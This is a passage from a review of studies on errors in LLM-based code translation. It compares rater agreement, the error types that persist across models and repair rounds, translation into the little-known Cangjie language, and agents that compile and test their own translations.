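Rater agreement is hard to compare:

- Pan and colleagues did not measure it.
- *Rectifier* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. That statistic compares two raters, and the paper does not explain how it covers four.
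- Fan and colleagues report high agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is designed for more than two raters.
- Zeng and colleagues report a kappa above 0.8, but for whether a translated file was valid, not for the type of error.
- Cheng and colleagues report 0.98, but the two raters were language models.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. One person defined the categories from 788 incorrect Cangjie programs that GPT-5 had written from descriptions. The two language models then labelled every failure using those definitions and the compiler's message. Most failures were compilation errors, so the message often made the category obvious.

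Raters can also agree on a doubtful label. Zeng and colleagues describe a Java method that compares two decimal numbers with `Objects.equals` and a Swift translation that uses `==`. They call this a code quality problem and recommend treating nearly equal numbers as equal. But the Java version also requires an exact match, so their fix would make the translation behave differently from its source.

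### Do errors of meaning outlast the others?

A compiler reports some translation errors, while others show up only as a wrong result. One might therefore expect better models and compiler feedback to remove compilation errors first and leave semantic errors.

Kowalczuk and colleagues' results seem to support this. Across their eight models, the share of translations that fail to compile ranges from 14% to 76%, while the share with wrong output stays between about 9% and 15%. But a translation has to compile and run to the end before it can give a wrong output. The last column below counts only translations that did so:

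| Model | Fails to compile | Wrong output | Wrong output among translations that ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 13.9% | 9.6% | 15% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 38.7% | 13.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3 | 57.7% | 8.6% | 32% |
| Mistral | 69.1% | 9.1% | 52% |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 76.3% | 12.0% | 76% |

Codestral and Mistral have almost the same overall rate of wrong outputs. But among translations that run to completion, about one in seven of Codestral's gives a wrong output, compared with about half of Mistral's. The true gap may be even larger, because the few programs Mistral translates into code that compiles are probably the easier ones. Better models therefore make fewer errors of meaning too. The overall rate hardly changes because many of the weaker models' translations don't compile, so their other mistakes aren't counted.

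The comparison of CodeGen and ChatGPT supports the same conclusion, since logic errors fell almost as much as syntactic ones. Newer models make even fewer errors. In the formal proofs described earlier, gpt-6-sol's translations of short C programs contained almost no genuine errors.

### What a round of repair changes

Pan and colleagues tested whether models could fix their own failures. The repair prompt contained the source program, the faulty translation and the resulting compiler log, stack trace or wrong output. For a wrong output, it also gave the test input and the expected result. They repeated the repair until a round raised a model's success rate by less than five percentage points.

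GPT-4's success rate rose by 12.33 points in the first round and 1.7 in the second. StarCoder, CodeGen and Llama 2 had one round each and gained between 2.0 and 3.6 points. The average gain for the four models was 5.5 points.

Pan and colleagues also tracked each of GPT-4's failures through the first round of repair. That round fully fixed 58% of compilation errors, 48% of functional errors, 45% of runtime errors and 43% of programs that never finished. Another 38% of the compilation errors turned into a different kind of failure. The gap between compilation and functional errors is only ten percentage points, perhaps because the prompt included the expected output. In the second round, most of the remaining failures stayed as they were.

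Kowalczuk and colleagues gave five related models a single round of similar feedback. The table shows percentages of all translations before and after repair:

| Model | Correct | Compilation error | Runtime error | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 56.3 → 70.3 | 13.9 → 8.7 | 20.2 → 12.9 | 9.6 → 8.0 |
| Mixtral | 23.1 → 33.2 | 48.0 → 40.7 | 14.7 → 12.0 | 14.2 → 14.1 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 27.5 → 32.7 | 38.7 → 33.7 | 20.6 → 20.5 | 13.2 → 13.1 |
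| Dolphin-Mistral | 22.7 → 26.1 | 46.1 → 51.2 | 16.1 → 12.2 | 15.1 → 10.5 |
| Mistral | 8.5 → 11.7 | 69.1 → 65.3 | 13.3 → 13.2 | 9.1 → 9.9 |

Codestral's compilation and runtime errors fell by more than a third, but its wrong outputs fell by only a sixth, so wrong outputs rose from 22% to 27% of its remaining failures. When Codestral removed an unused Go import, the program sometimes compiled but then turned out to have a logic error. Such cases added new wrong outputs to the count, so the model may have fixed more of the old ones than the net decrease in the table suggests.

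Dolphin-Mistral is a counterexample. On AVATAR, its compilation errors rose from 51% to 71%, while runtime errors and wrong outputs together fell by 20 points. Its success rate rose by less than one point, so most of the programs that had compiled and then failed seem to have stopped compiling. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute this to new syntax errors and, in part, to the models' limited context windows.

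*Rectifier* repairs translations with a separate small model, a version of CodeT5+ trained on other models' translations that had been corrected by hand. It fixed 127 of CodeLlama's 1,219 failures (10.4%), including 13.5% of compilation errors and 7.1% each of runtime and functional errors. The paper labels these rates as Python to Java on CodeNet, but the overall rate for that set was 24.4%, so they probably cover all of CodeLlama's failures. The training data included corrected translations of programs from the same benchmarks, so it may have contained the right answers for some of the programs tested.

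### A language that models barely know

Cangjie is a harder test because models have seen little of it in training. Cheng and colleagues hand-translated 164 functions and 84 classes from existing Python benchmarks, with tests for each. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 correctly translated only 6.5% of the Python programs into Cangjie.

Cheng and colleagues then added a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar to the prompt. GPT-5's score rose to 37.9%. These are the failures of all six models, out of 1,488 attempts, with counts calculated from the published shares:

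| First failure | Plain prompt | With the grammar summary |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign syntax | 1,145 (82.0%) | 269 (27.2%) |
| API or library | 195 (14.0%) | 420 (42.4%) |
| Type or mutability | 45 (3.2%) | 166 (16.8%) |
| Duplicate definition | 1 (0.1%) | 101 (10.2%) |
| Crash | 7 (0.5%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Wrong output | 1 (0.1%) | 26 (2.6%) |
| All failures | 1,396 | 990 |

Here the number of library errors rises, and so does their share. The summary probably didn't cause many of these errors. Once the grammar was right, the compiler could reach calls to functions that Cangjie doesn't have. The duplicate definitions arose when a model added its own `main` function, which clashed with the one in the test program.

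Wrong outputs were still rare in translation, but the grammar summary made them more visible. With the same summary, they made up a larger share of failures, 9.2%, when the models wrote Cangjie from a description. A model translating from Python already has the algorithm, so it has less to get wrong.

With the grammar summary, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the function tasks from a description, but adding the Python solution lowered this to 44.5%. Its compilation rate fell by about as much, which suggests that it copied Python patterns that Cangjie doesn't allow.

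### Agents that compile and test their own work

When the language is unfamiliar, compilation errors can persist even if an agent can run the compiler as often as it needs. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5 in the Codex agent, which also had the language's documentation, translated 191 of the 248 programs correctly. Of the 57 failures, 49 did not compile and eight compiled but failed the tests.

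The Android study found a different pattern. Zeng and colleagues' agents checked the Swift code and gave GPT-4o up to three rounds to correct each problem. Syntax errors fell from 130 to zero, and the share of valid files rose from 43.2% to 70.7%. A file counted as valid if it passed the syntax check and two readers judged that it preserved the original's core functions. Nearly 30% of files therefore still failed despite having no syntax errors. None of the five apps could be built without substantial further human work, partly because of missing libraries and differences between the two platforms.

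Ibrahimzada and colleagues let ReCodeAgent repair its translations for up to five rounds, then checked the results with 2,107 tests that the agents had not seen:

| Translation | Passed | Failed | Never ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Rust | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| Java to Python | 1,078 | 103 | 0 |
| Python to JavaScript | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| C to Rust | 441 | 45 | 137 |

Even for the same agents, the errors that persist depend on the language pair. In translations from C to Rust, three-quarters of the tests that didn't pass never ran, almost all because the project failed to compile. In translations from Java to Python, all the tests that didn't pass did run, although at least one of them was itself wrong.

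Running the tests clearly helps. When Ibrahimzada and colleagues removed the validation agent, the overall pass rate fell by 30.3 percentage points. But a system that stops when its own tests pass will keep any error those tests miss. ReCodeAgent's translation of Commons CLI passed all 381 tests that ReCodeAgent had translated itself, but failed 21 of the 381 independently validated versions. Some of those 21 failures may be due to faulty tests, but we can't tell how many from the totals.

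In very large projects, such as those in RepoMod-Bench, errors that a compiler can't detect are already the main problem. Many of the failures in these projects may come from missing features rather than misunderstood code, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

None of the six taxonomies covers a GPT-6 model, so the root causes of the newest models' failures are largely unknown. The repair studies track symptoms from round to round, but they don't show whether a wrong output after repair comes from an old mistake or a new one. Also, none of the six studies had raters label the same failures under two taxonomies, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the categories.
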